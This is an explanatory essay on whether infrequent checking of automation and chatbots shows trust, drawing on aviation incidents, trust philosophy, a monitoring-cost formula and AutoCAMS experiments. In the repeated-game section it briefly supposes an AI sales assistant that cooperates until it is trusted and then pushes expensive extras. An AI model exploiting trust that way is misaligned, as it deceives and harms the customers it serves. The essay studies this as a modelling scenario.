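# Checking Behaviour as a Measure of Trust in Automation and AI

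## What counts as checking, and what is it supposed to show about trust?

Checking behaviour is anything people do to find out whether an automated system or its output is right. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, record it partly because a failure nobody looks for can do harm for a long time. They also use it to measure trust, reasoning that a person who seldom checks a system presumably trusts it. Researchers developed this reasoning for aircraft and industrial plants, and people now apply it to chatbots.

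An automatic controller runs the feed pump in a dairy plant. Every few minutes, between other jobs, an operator in the control room glances at the flow gauge.

An airline pilot sees the fire warning for the left engine light up. Before shutting the engine down, he checks whether its temperature and other gauges also indicate a fire.

A man asks a chatbot whether he can safely take two medicines together. The chatbot's answer is yes, followed by a small link to a medical site. He has to decide whether to open the link or accept the answer without checking it.

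### Trust, reliance and the kinds of checking

Checking is the general term for all of these acts. The operator is *monitoring*, which means looking repeatedly at the displays of a running system. The pilot is *cross-checking*, which means comparing a system's alarm, diagnosis or answer with an independent source of information. If the man opens the link, that is *verification*, a check of one particular output before he accepts it. The terms partly overlap, since a man who verifies an answer by reading a medical site is also comparing it with another source. The overlap matters little as long as researchers state which acts they counted.

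*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, treats trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour. A person relies on a system when she acts on its output or leaves a task to it, whether or not she trusts it. Lee and See take the distinction from a general model by the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but still run the process by hand because she has no time to switch the controller on.

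In the dairy pump example, trust, reliance, monitoring, cross-checking and verification can each change without the others. Suppose the controller also sounds an alarm when it detects a blockage, and before each batch it proposes a new flow rate, which the operator can accept or change. A colleague mentions that the same model misbehaved at another plant. Her trust drops, but she is too busy to run the pump manually, so she leaves it on automatic and glances at the gauge as often as before. Her reliance can also change while her trust stays the same, if she switches to manual for an hour to stay in practice. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) reports that many airline crews turned off their autopilots for the same reason. Her monitoring can fall by itself if a valve starts leaking across the room and she doesn't look at the pump for twenty minutes. If the maintenance staff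 fit a level sensor in the tank, she can start cross-checking every blockage alarm against it without looking at the flow gauge more often. And if a new rule makes her redo the arithmetic behind each proposed rate, she goes from never verifying the rates to verifying every one, while she accepts the same rates and trusts the controller as much as before.

Looking at a display is also only the first part of a check. Wiener and Curry give the example of a pilot who has 40 gallons of fuel left and is 100 miles from the destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. The remaining half hour of flight needs 50 gallons. A pilot who reads the gauge correctly but doesn't do this calculation can monitor the fuel without noticing that it will run out before the aircraft arrives.

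### Complacency, automation bias and warranted trust

Seldom checking a system may be sensible if the system is good enough. Trust is *warranted* when the system's reliability justifies it. Lee and See call a match between trust and capability good calibration; trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Trust can also be warranted for one function and not for another. A pilot might have good grounds for trusting an autopilot to hold a heading, but poor grounds for trusting the device that levels the aircraft off at a chosen altitude.

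*Complacency* is the usual word for too little checking. The most usable definition is checking less than a stated standard requires, with a risk of missed failures. This definition depends on the standard, and engineers have tried to work out how often an operator should look at a given display. The early aviation definitions described a state of mind and included no such standard. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) quotes the 1976 coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme through which pilots and air traffic controllers report hazards. In the manual, Charles Billings and four colleagues defined complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 Earl Wiener, co-author of *Flight-Deck Automation*, called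 it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion".

The 1976 wording combines a feeling, a lapse in watching, and a judgment that the person's assumption that all was well was unjustified. An investigator who knows where and when a pilot looked has evidence only of the lapse. Critics whose objections appear on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, argue that "self-satisfaction" only replaces one label with another and doesn't explain how the feeling would arise and then make someone less vigilant. Later researchers have tended to drop the feeling from the definition. *Automation-induced complacency potential*, a paper on a questionnaire for measuring how prone people are to complacency, defines complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". That is easier to measure, but it no longer includes any reason for the poor monitoring.

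A related idea is *automation bias*, which means using an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can produce two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not signal it. Prinzel describes an airliner that crashed just after take-off from Detroit in August 1987, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the wing flaps and slats or used the taxi checklist that would have caught this, and the take-off warning system, which was not working, did not alert them. A *commission error* is following a system's wrong advice. Wiener and Curry describe a false stall warning that shook the control column of a DC-9 as it accelerated for take-off at Denver. Although airspeed and pitch were normal, the crew abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

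The Denver case shows a difficulty with inferring trust from behaviour. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, so they had some reason to doubt this one. They acted on it anyway, in a split second, because trying to take off in an aircraft that would not fly would be worse than overrunning the runway.

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought them together, arguing that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

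### The inference and its rivals

The inference examined here is that a low checking rate shows high trust. The *checking rate* is the share of outputs that a person checks, or the number of looks per unit of time. By this reasoning, someone who opens the sources behind 5 out of 100 chatbot answers trusts the chatbot more than someone who opens the sources behind 50. People also infer low trust from frequent checking. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives continuous monitoring as an example of not trusting an automated system enough. People often go further and conclude that someone who checks little trusts the system too much and is complacent. That conclusion needs separate evidence about how reliable the system is.

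How strongly checking behaviour supports a conclusion about trust depends partly on what trust means. Lee and See found the word used for an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and the state of being vulnerable. If trust is the act of leaving a system alone, a low checking rate shows trust by definition. Some theorists come close to this view, holding that trusting something consists partly in relying on it with little monitoring. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See hold, whether low checking reflects trust is an empirical question. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, so a researcher who infers trust from checking has to account for everything else that can affect behaviour. A comparative inference seems safer to me than an absolute one, because if the same person checks one system less than another under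 the same conditions, there are fewer other possible explanations for the difference.

Researchers still have good reasons to want a behavioural measure. An operator who stops to fill in a questionnaire about her trust stops watching the plant, and the question may remind her that the controller can fail. Her rating may reflect what she thinks the experimenter wants to hear, or average over an hour in which her trust rose and fell. Researchers can log her glances or clicks while she works, with a timestamp for each one.

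A short log has many possible causes. Suppose the man with the two medicines doesn't open the link. He may trust the chatbot with good reason, because he has found it right on such questions many times. He may trust it without good reason, because the answer was fluent. His workload may leave no attention for the link, if a child is crying in the next room. Checking may take too much time or money, if the source is forty pages long or behind a paywall. The stakes may be low, if he asked out of curiosity and takes neither medicine. He may know that he lacks the skill to judge a pharmacology paper. Or he may be unable to check because the link is dead. Only the first two of these seven explanations are about trust, and they call for opposite responses.

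On a clear night in December 1972, the pilots of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land at Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. According to Wiener and Curry, the crew put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet and became absorbed in the light; the captain and first officer had removed the bulb assembly and were struggling to put it back. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly into the ground, even though its instruments were working and a chime had signalled the loss of altitude. An observer would have counted very few looks at the altimeter. Perhaps the crew trusted the autopilot to hold the altitude, and perhaps the bulb took all their attention. Both could easily be true, since handing altitude control to the autopilot freed them to work on the bulb.

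In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) uses the same crash as an example of distraction. She reports that Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in the NASA reporting system and found that failure to monitor was the major problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, while over-reliance on automation, a separate category, was less frequent. Incident reports are weak evidence of why pilots fail to monitor, because pilots may find it easier to admit to distraction than to misplaced trust. Still, the result fits Wiener and Curry's general remark that monitoring usually comes second to tasks that some event has made urgent.

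Sometimes the equipment takes away the means of checking. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) reproduces a pilot's account of a landing at San Francisco with flaps that would not extend fully. The pilot deliberately descended faster than usual, which set off the ground proximity warning, and the alarm was so loud that the crew could no longer call out speed, sink rate and height to one another. At the Miami air traffic control centre, the radar data processing failed for five minutes in May 1976, and so did the indication that the display was frozen. The controllers' screens still looked normal, so checking them more often would not necessarily have helped.

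### From the cockpit to the chatbot

People in aviation worried about complacency well before anyone measured it. NASA's reporting system opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, most of them from pilots and other aircrew. Billings and colleagues already identified automation as a source of human problems that the industry might not fully understand. Four years later, Wiener and Curry printed a letter from a flight training manager who had noticed "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The problem showed when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and the airline doubled part of their training time. The letter doesn't mention how often the officers checked anything, which gives an idea of how broadly people used the word "complacency". Wiener and Curry also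 listed open questions, including when operators will check whether an alarm is valid. In 1981 Wiener called for research on complacency itself, having seen how often the term appeared in incident reports and accident analyses. Prinzel counts an experiment published in 1989 among the first such studies.

In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. From the late 1980s Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee, who later co-wrote *Trust in automation*, studied that idea in the laboratory. They built simulated process plants, including one for pasteurizing milk, in which volunteers could leave the controls on automatic or work them by hand, and asked the volunteers to rate their trust. With a simulator, researchers could decide when a pump would fail and then compare the ratings with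 the volunteers' behaviour, which they could not do with accident reports.

Chatbots and AI search tools have since given people with no operator training the same choice of whether to check. When an answer includes links, opening one is like glancing at the gauge, and software can log every click. The comparison is imperfect because plant operators are paid to check the flow gauge and can read it in a second, whereas it isn't a user's job to open a cited web page, which may take ten minutes to read. Users may also open a page simply because the subject interests them.

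## Why would someone who trusts more check less?

One reason trust would reduce checking is that checking takes time and attention, and a person who expects a system to be right expects to gain little from checking it. Some theorists propose a closer connection. In their view, called *trust as anti-monitoring*, relying with little monitoring is part of trust itself.

### Economising on supervision

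*How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in 2013 that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", and that anyone who increases these displays decreasing trust. Someone who economises on monitoring may still do some. A manager who reads one in ten of her accountant's reports can still trust him, though less than if she read none.

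In this literature, monitoring covers more than looking at displays. Loi and colleagues use a definition from the trust theorists Castelfranchi and Falcone, which includes both finding out whether the other party has done the job and stepping in when something goes wrong. Verifying a chatbot's answer and correcting a junior colleague's draft are both monitoring in this sense. Looking up someone's reputation before deciding to rely on them is not, because the reliance hasn't begun.

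Other definitions link trust and checking more loosely. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Loi and colleagues cite this as indirect support for their view, but it can also be read as counting against it. A boss may be willing to leave an employee alone and still look in every day for some other reason. Her visits are compatible with trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, whereas Baier's remark suggests that each extra visit displays a little less trust.

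The philosopher Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, explains why a trusting person might skip even an easy check. He borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a *preemptive reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The standard example is an order from a recognised authority, which gives a soldier a reason not to act on his own view of the matter. Keren argues that believing someone to be trustworthy gives a similar reason not to act on worries about being let down. His example is a parent who hears the baby crying but says that the babysitter can be trusted, and goes on watching the show. The parent treats the babysitter's trustworthiness as a reason not to weigh the crying against the babysitter's record in the first place.

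When people rely on each other for beliefs, their main precaution is to look at other evidence. Keren imagines two doctors, Reina and Rebecca, who each examine a patient and then compare diagnoses. They can openly rely on each other. Two other doctors, Tim and Tom, can't each knowingly base his diagnosis on the other's word, because then nothing about the patient would support either diagnosis. Reina's own examination protects her if Rebecca is wrong, and she would have skipped it if she had just taken Rebecca's word. In a later handbook chapter, Keren describes trusting a speaker as relying on the speaker alone and declining to use other evidence. A chatbot user who accepts an answer without opening the link does something similar, provided that he skips the link because he believes the chatbot is trustworthy.

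That proviso matters because, on Keren's account, the same behaviour can show trust or not, depending on the reason for it. If a shop owner leaves an employee alone with the till and turns on a security camera in case he steals, Keren says, she doesn't really trust him, even if she believes he is honest. If she runs the camera only to get footage for training new staff, that shows no lack of trust. And if she meant to turn it on but was so nervous about him that she forgot, leaving it off doesn't show trust. An observer who knew only whether the camera was on would misread the last two cases.

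Saving effort is more central to Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, which deals with software agents that trade with one another. Each agent calculates the share of a potential partner's past attempts at similar tasks that succeeded. If the share is above a threshold, the agent trusts the partner and doesn't supervise it. Agents can make a purchase without trust, but trust reduces the buyer's effort. Taddeo therefore treats trust as a property of the purchase that changes how it takes place, rather than as a separate relation between buyer and seller. *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (Taddeo, 2017) gives a human example in which Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed for the day. If Bob trusts her, he needn't walk to the shop or ask how she knows.

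### Putting a price on monitoring

Loi and colleagues turn the idea into a number. Let G be what a person expects to gain if her partner succeeds, L what she expects to lose if the partner fails, and m the amount she plans to spend on monitoring, including the value of her own time. Her confidence in success depends on how much she monitors, so they write it as p(m). The *stakes* are then the expected gain minus the expected loss:

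S = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

In one example, Claire, the chief executive of a company, hands an innovation project to her employees. She puts the gain from success at G = $150,000 and the loss from failure at L = $100,000, and she plans to spend m = $65,000 on monitoring. With that much monitoring, she thinks the chance of success is 0.86. The stakes are 0.86 × $150,000 − 0.14 × $100,000, or $115,000.

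Loi and colleagues require any measure of trust to satisfy two axioms:

- If Claire's view of her team's reliability stays the same, the more she monitors the team, the less she trusts it.
- If her monitoring stays the same, the higher the stakes, the more she trusts the team.

G and L stay constant in both axioms, so a bigger prize doesn't count as more trust. If monitoring is also unchanged, the stakes can rise only when Claire comes to think the team is more likely to succeed at that level of monitoring.

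To get from the axioms to a number, they set trust at 1 when there is no monitoring and let it fall as monitoring increases. The fall is steeper when the stakes are low:

dt/dm = −t^q / S(m)

Here t is the level of trust, and q is a constant that controls how fast trust falls. Claire thinks her team would have a 60% chance of success with no monitoring, and that enough monitoring would make success certain. Loi and colleagues assume that her confidence rises linearly with monitoring between these two points. With q = 2, the solution is t = 1 / (1 + ln(S(m)/S(0))), where S(0), the stakes without monitoring, is $50,000. Claire's trust is about 0.55, where 1 is full trust.

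The formula also shows why confidence that Claire gains by monitoring more doesn't count as trust. The top row of the table below is Loi and colleagues' example. The other rows use the same formula with one input changed.

| | Planned monitoring | Confidence with no monitoring | Confidence with planned monitoring | Stakes | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $65,000 | 60% | 86% | $115,000 | 55% |
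| Claire monitors more | $90,000 | 60% | 96% | $140,000 | 49% |
| Claire thinks better of her team | $65,000 | 70% | 96% | $140,000 | 62% |

Claire can become 96% confident either by supervising more or by raising her opinion of the team. If she supervises more, her trust falls, because she now relies more on her own supervision and her opinion of the team hasn't improved. Similarly, someone who is sure of a chatbot's answer because she has read all six of its sources is mostly confident in the sources and her own reading.

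Counting Claire's checks isn't enough to do this calculation. G, L and p are her own estimates, so a researcher has to ask her for them. To find q, the researcher also has to ask how much she trusts the team at very low levels of monitoring. If q is close to 1 instead of 2, her 55% becomes 43%. The count may not even match m, because m is the monitoring Claire planned at the outset and stays the same if she doubles the number of meetings after bad news.

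### When comparisons fail

Loi and colleagues say the measure allows meaningful comparisons of trust only within a fixed context. They define context as everything, apart from the partner's reliability, that affects what monitoring achieves. For example, $30,000 of a professor's supervision might give a doctoral student a 60% chance of finishing a dissertation but only a 5% chance of publishing in a top journal. The same money buys more hours of supervision where professors earn less, and better surveillance once cameras get cheaper. It may achieve little where workers resent control and try to undermine it.

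This condition rules out many tempting comparisons. Suppose one chatbot links to the exact paragraph behind its answer and another links to a forty-page report. If people open the first chatbot's links more often, they don't necessarily trust it less, because each check takes less effort and they probably learn more from it.

A person may also skip monitoring because the partner is too bad at the job for monitoring to help. Loi and colleagues describe a worker who misunderstands feedback and forgets corrections, so supervising him achieves almost nothing. His manager relies on him for simple tasks, which he can do in his own clumsy way, and leaves him alone. If he became more conscientious, and therefore more trustworthy, supervision would start to work and she would have a reason to monitor him more.

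The counterexample assumes that monitoring works by correcting the person being monitored. A user who finds a mistake in a chatbot's answer can discard the answer whether or not the chatbot learns from the mistake, so a poor system usually gives her more reason to check. The counterexample fits better where the user has no alternative to the output or needs only a rough result. A traveller who reads menus with a bad translation app may never check it, but that doesn't show that he trusts it much.

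Loi and colleagues' formula fixes trust at 1 when there is no monitoring (m = 0) and the person expects to gain on balance. In that case the measure can't come out low for untrustworthy partners, as Loi and colleagues expect it to. Claire would score full trust whether she gave her unsupervised team a 45% or a 95% chance of success. This is hard to reconcile with the axiom that higher stakes mean more trust. The formula also can't distinguish between people who never check, though they may have very different opinions of the system.

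### Explanations and efficiency

Designers of AI systems often hope that people will trust a system more if it explains its outputs. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi argue that an explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the user's belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads the user, with good reason, to monitor the system less.

They doubt that explanations can do this for a doctor who uses a diagnostic system, because tests on many cases are better evidence of how often the system is right, and because studying an explanation is itself a form of monitoring. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it, since it is more accurate on average than doctors with his level of experience. An explanation tool then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the AI are far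 from the lesion. The explanation has given him a better way to check the system, and he keeps his own diagnosis.

The doctor's patient, however, may have reason to trust more. If explanations help doctors catch the AI's mistakes, the doctor and the AI together become more reliable, and the patient has less reason to supervise them. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust medical AI only if it can trust at least some doctors not to trust the AI fully. They argue from principle, without experimental data, and acknowledge that explanations may lead some doctors to check less without justification.

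The same paper describes four physicians to show that how often someone checks a system doesn't by itself reveal why. A well-trained physician knows the system's error patterns and, with good reason, hardly checks it. A naive enthusiast checks just as little because colleagues praised the system or because it is pleasant to use. A careful physician checks a great deal because she believes the system is trustworthy as long as someone supervises it. A sceptical newcomer who has never used the system and has no settled opinion of it also checks a great deal.

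Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from what people want when they rely on AI. They want to follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong, to do so with little effort, and to base their reliance on what the system can really do. On this account, trust measures how efficient the reliance is. In one example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. He follows and overrules it as correctly as his colleagues do, but he keeps rereading its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He trusts the system less than his colleagues do because he needs more effort to get the same results.

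One advantage of this account is that Ferrario can speak of trust in AI without first settling whether a machine can have goodwill or moral commitment, since efficiency requires neither. A drawback is that anyone who relies on a system must trust it to some degree. That fits poorly with the dairy operator who distrusts her pump controller but relies on it because she is too busy to run the pump by hand. Ferrario also acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically validated the quantitative model, although one experiment on chatbot citations has applied the anti-monitoring idea.

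### Occasional checks in a repeated game

In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) ask whether someone benefits from checking a partner only occasionally. They use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain more in a single round by exploiting the other. For example, an online sales assistant cooperates if it recommends what suits the customer and defects if it pushes an expensive extra.

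Tit-for-Tat, a classic strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check the partner every round. Han and colleagues add a trusting strategy that begins in the same way. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the trusting player cooperates by default and checks with a probability of 25% per round. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to Tit-for-Tat.

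In Han and colleagues' standard setting, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round and each check deducts a quarter of a point. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, Tit-for-Tat loses 12.5 points to checking, while the trusting player checks about 15 times on average and loses about 3.7 points. Han and colleagues let the strategies compete in a model population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever does better. The trusting strategy was the most common as long as each check deducted no more than about 0.3 points. When checks deducted nothing, Tit-for-Tat also did well.

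A player who checks too seldom can be exploited. One rival strategy cooperates until its partner trusts it, then defects every time. At the 25% checking rate, the trusting player loses about four rounds on average before finding out, and at 5% it would lose about 18. Han and colleagues found that the trusting strategy did best at an intermediate rate, unless checks cost nothing, when checking every round was best. The trusting strategy also failed in short interactions with very high stakes, where later cooperation couldn't make up for a single betrayal.

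In this model, trust leads to less checking because each check lowers the player's payoff. Without that loss, even a player with a reliable partner would have no reason to skip a check. The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that some partners wait until they are trusted before exploiting that trust. The second assumption fits a sales assistant whose owner profits from expensive recommendations better than it fits a pump controller. Han and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses for experiments with people.

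### Can a careful person trust and still check?

A pilot may be certain that the autopilot is holding altitude and still read the altimeter every few minutes, because procedure requires it or because she has done so for twenty years. It seems wrong to conclude from these checks that she trusts the autopilot less, as we might if checking less were part of trusting.

Loi and colleagues' formula counts monitoring against trust even when the person has no doubts. If Claire were certain her team would succeed without supervision and still spent $65,000 on supervising them, her trust would be about 70%. Loi and colleagues accept such results and call this monitoring arguably irrational. But the pilot's checks are sensible, because they follow a safety procedure. Their discussion of threats suggests a better answer. If somebody forced Claire to stop monitoring, her restraint would not be evidence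 of how trustworthy she thought her team was. The same reasoning applies to checks that a rule forces someone to make.

Keren's emphasis on reasons leads to a similar answer. In one of his cases, a captain orders a sergeant to act as if he trusted Private Smith. The sergeant takes no precautions, but he doesn't trust Smith, because he is acting on the order and not on any belief about Smith. Similarly, a sergeant who inspects Smith's kit only because the rules require him to inspect everyone's isn't showing distrust. Neither is a person who glances at a dial out of habit, since she isn't guarding against anything. The pilot is a harder case if she agrees with the rule's purpose and reads the altimeter in case the autopilot fails. She is then taking a precaution, and Keren would have to say that her trust is incomplete.

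Ferrario considers a case where checking is a duty. Bob's hospital requires a fixed series of checks whenever he uses the AI, yet his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in the system. This suggests inferring trust by comparing how much people who work under the same rule check beyond what it requires. A pilot who reads the altimeter every minute, when procedure requires a reading every five minutes, gives some evidence of doubt.

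High-stakes voluntary checks are the hardest for the theory to explain. Keren grants that a person can firmly believe something and still take every precaution because the consequences of being wrong would be so serious. He calls this belief without trust. By Lee and See's definition, the same person may trust the system highly, and she would probably say so on a questionnaire while checking everything. The theory therefore does not guarantee that people who report more trust will check less.

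## How do researchers record and score checking?

To find out whether people who trust a system check it less, researchers need a record of the checks. Many have instead made an automated system fail and noted whether the operator caught the failure, and how quickly. According to *Automation-induced complacency potential*, researchers have often measured complacency as a complete failure to detect an error or an unacceptably slow response to it. Both measure a result of checking, so researchers have to guess at the checking itself. If the dairy operator misses a blocked pump, she may not have looked at the flow gauge for half an hour, or she may have looked just before the blockage and been about to look again. The method also gives only one observation per failure. Realistic systems seldom fail, so a researcher who uses one learns almost nothing about how people check it while it works.

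Eye trackers come closer to measuring checking, because they record where the operator looked and when. But an operator can look at a gauge without taking in the reading, and she can hear a problem with a pump without looking at anything. The recording also doesn't show why she looked. An operator looking at the flow gauge may be testing whether the controller works or copying the flow rate into the shift log.

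### Hiding the readings

An *information-access paradigm* is an experiment that hides the raw data until the participant clicks to open them, so that each look is logged. *Raw data* are the readings or documents from which a system derived its output. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have run a series of these experiments with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system.

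In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervise five subsystems that automatically keep a cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within a target range. As smaller tasks, they write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, about twice a minute. Occasionally there is a fault, such as a leaking or stuck valve or a failed sensor. A red alarm then comes on, a clock starts counting the seconds, and an automated aid called AFIRA names the fault.

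AFIRA may be wrong, and the participant can check it against the tank levels, the flow rates and a graph of each subsystem's recent history. These are hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. When the participant has seen enough, he sends a repair order. The repair takes a minute, and if he has ordered the wrong one, the alarm stays red.

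The researchers then score the check against a list, made beforehand, of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, usually two to four. If a leak takes four readings to confirm and the participant opens three before ordering the repair, his score is 3/4, or 0.75. A score of 0 means he accepted the diagnosis without opening any of the four, and 1 means he opened them all. If he opens the same tank level three times, it counts once. A reading he opened ten seconds before the alarm doesn't count, although he may still remember it.

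Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) used this method with 24 participants, whose aid detected faults, diagnosed them and helped to manage them. During training, one group received some false diagnoses, while a control group was only told that the aid might fail. In the test, the first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did. When the aid was reporting no fault, however, the first group looked at the plant no more than the control group. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, describe this second result as exploratory, with no clear-cut interpretation. The participants may have learned to doubt the diagnoses while still expecting the alarm to go off whenever something broke.

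Bahner and colleagues tested that possibility by reversing the failures. This time the aid's diagnoses in training were always right, but for half of the participants it failed to report two of the ten faults. The researchers used data from 23 students. They measured checking between faults by counting clicks per minute during the last two minutes before a fault. Students who had experienced the missed faults made about 19 clicks a minute, and the others about 14. They measured checking of the diagnoses by the share of relevant readings that each student opened, which averaged about 60% with no difference between the groups.

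A researcher who recorded only clicks in the quiet periods would have reported that the training made people check more, while one who recorded only clicks after an alarm would have reported no effect. Clicks in the quiet periods are monitoring, and clicks after an alarm are verification of one diagnosis. A reported change in "checking" could refer to either unless the study names the act.

Hiding the readings also changes the task. An operator in a real control room can often take in a gauge in passing, whereas an AutoCAMS participant has to decide to look, click, and read the number before it disappears. Participants may therefore look less often, or more deliberately, than they would with an open display. The log also records only that a participant opened a reading, and some participants opened every reading they needed but still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

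### Timing the decision

Time before acceptance is easier to record than readings, since software only has to log when an output appeared and when the person accepted it. But people also spend this time on things other than checking.

Manzey and colleagues compared aids that did more or less of the work. The simplest aid named the fault and left the repair to the participant. The most automated aid also planned the repair and carried it out once the participant confirmed. Participants with the most automated aid took less time between the alarm and their decision, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as less time spent on verification. But the groups opened similar shares of the necessary readings overall, and participants with the most automated aid skipped more of the checking steps only on the hardest faults. They probably saved some of the time by checking less, but they also had less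 to do, because they confirmed a plan while the others had to choose a repair order from a menu.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that participants who had seen the aid fail at the start of the session opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for participants without that experience. The time the two groups took did not differ significantly. An extra click takes about a second, which can easily be lost among the seconds people spend reading the diagnosis and deciding. Time is therefore a poor substitute for a log of readings, but it may be a useful addition, because a person who opens four readings in two seconds has probably not compared them.

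### Records from ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only the traces people leave to work with. If the man with the two medicines clicks on the chatbot's link, the company can log the click. If he rests the pointer on the link and a preview shows the name of the medical site, the software may log a hover. A hover may mean that he learned what he wanted from the name alone, or only that the pointer crossed the link on its way to something else. Phones usually have no pointer, so there is no hover to log.

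He might also phone a pharmacist, or type the same question into a search engine in another window. Both are cross-checks, and arguably better than reading a page the chatbot picked, but neither appears in the chatbot's log, so the answer looks unchecked. Experimenters can record such checks by putting the second source inside the experiment, for example behind a button that shows another adviser's opinion, and counting how often people press it. They still miss the participant who already knows the answer and checks the advice against her own memory instead of pressing the button.

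Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, which leaves a different kind of trace. Software can log each test run and whether the code passed. But in many projects the tests start automatically whenever somebody saves a change, so a run may not reflect any decision by the programmer. A colleague who reads the new code line by line without running it leaves no record. If the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task, and the code will still pass.

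The main attraction of questionnaires is that they can cover different kinds of checking at once. An item such as "I double-check it" lets a person count a call to a pharmacist. But respondents have to remember what they did over weeks, decide whether a quick glance was a double-check, and admit to an employer or researcher that they skipped a check. An answer of "usually" may mean half the time to one person and nine times in ten to another. The item also doesn't distinguish someone who checks every important answer from someone who checks every answer a little.

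Some complacency questionnaires include items that don't concern checking. A report by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes a 20-item scale of complacency potential that its developers tested on 139 undergraduates and then on another 175. One item asks people to rate the statement that cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. Someone can agree with this and still count the notes every time. The developers analysed which answers went together, and one of the resulting groups of items concerned trust. Because such a scale partly measures trust, a link between its scores and ratings of trust is weak evidence that trusting people check less.

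### Rate, depth and selectivity

Researchers can calculate several scores from a record of checking. The checking rate reflects only how often a person checks, however briefly. *Checking depth* is the share of the information needed for a full check that the person actually opened, so the AutoCAMS score measures depth. *Selectivity* is the checking rate for wrong outputs minus the checking rate for right ones.

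Checking rate and depth can differ widely. One participant might open one of the four necessary readings at every alarm, which gives him a rate of 100% and a depth of 25%. Another might open all four at every fourth alarm and accept the other diagnoses without opening any readings, which gives her a rate of 25% and an average depth, over all alarms, of 25%. She will have the information to catch a wrong diagnosis whenever she checks one, but he may never have enough. Average depth alone doesn't distinguish these two participants, and a group average can also hide a few people who open nothing.

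Selectivity measures something that the other two scores cannot. Suppose Nadia and Piotr receive the same 100 answers from a chatbot, 10 of which are wrong, and each person checks 20 answers.

| | Nadia | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Wrong answers checked | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Right answers checked | 11 of 90 (12%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Selectivity | 78 percentage points | 0 |
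| Wrong answers accepted unchecked | 1 | 8 |

Nadia and Piotr have the same checking rate, so by that measure they trust the chatbot equally. But Nadia seems to notice when an answer is doubtful, perhaps because she knows the subject, and she accepts most of the rest. Piotr's checks are unrelated to whether the answer is right. He may be choosing at random, or routinely opening the source of every fifth answer.

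The advantage of Piotr's method is that it lets him estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. If his checks reveal every mistake, he finds 2 errors in 20 answers and correctly concludes that the chatbot is wrong about 10% of the time. Nadia finds 9 errors in 20. Unless she allows for having picked out the suspicious answers, she will think the chatbot is wrong almost half the time, and she may end up trusting it too little.

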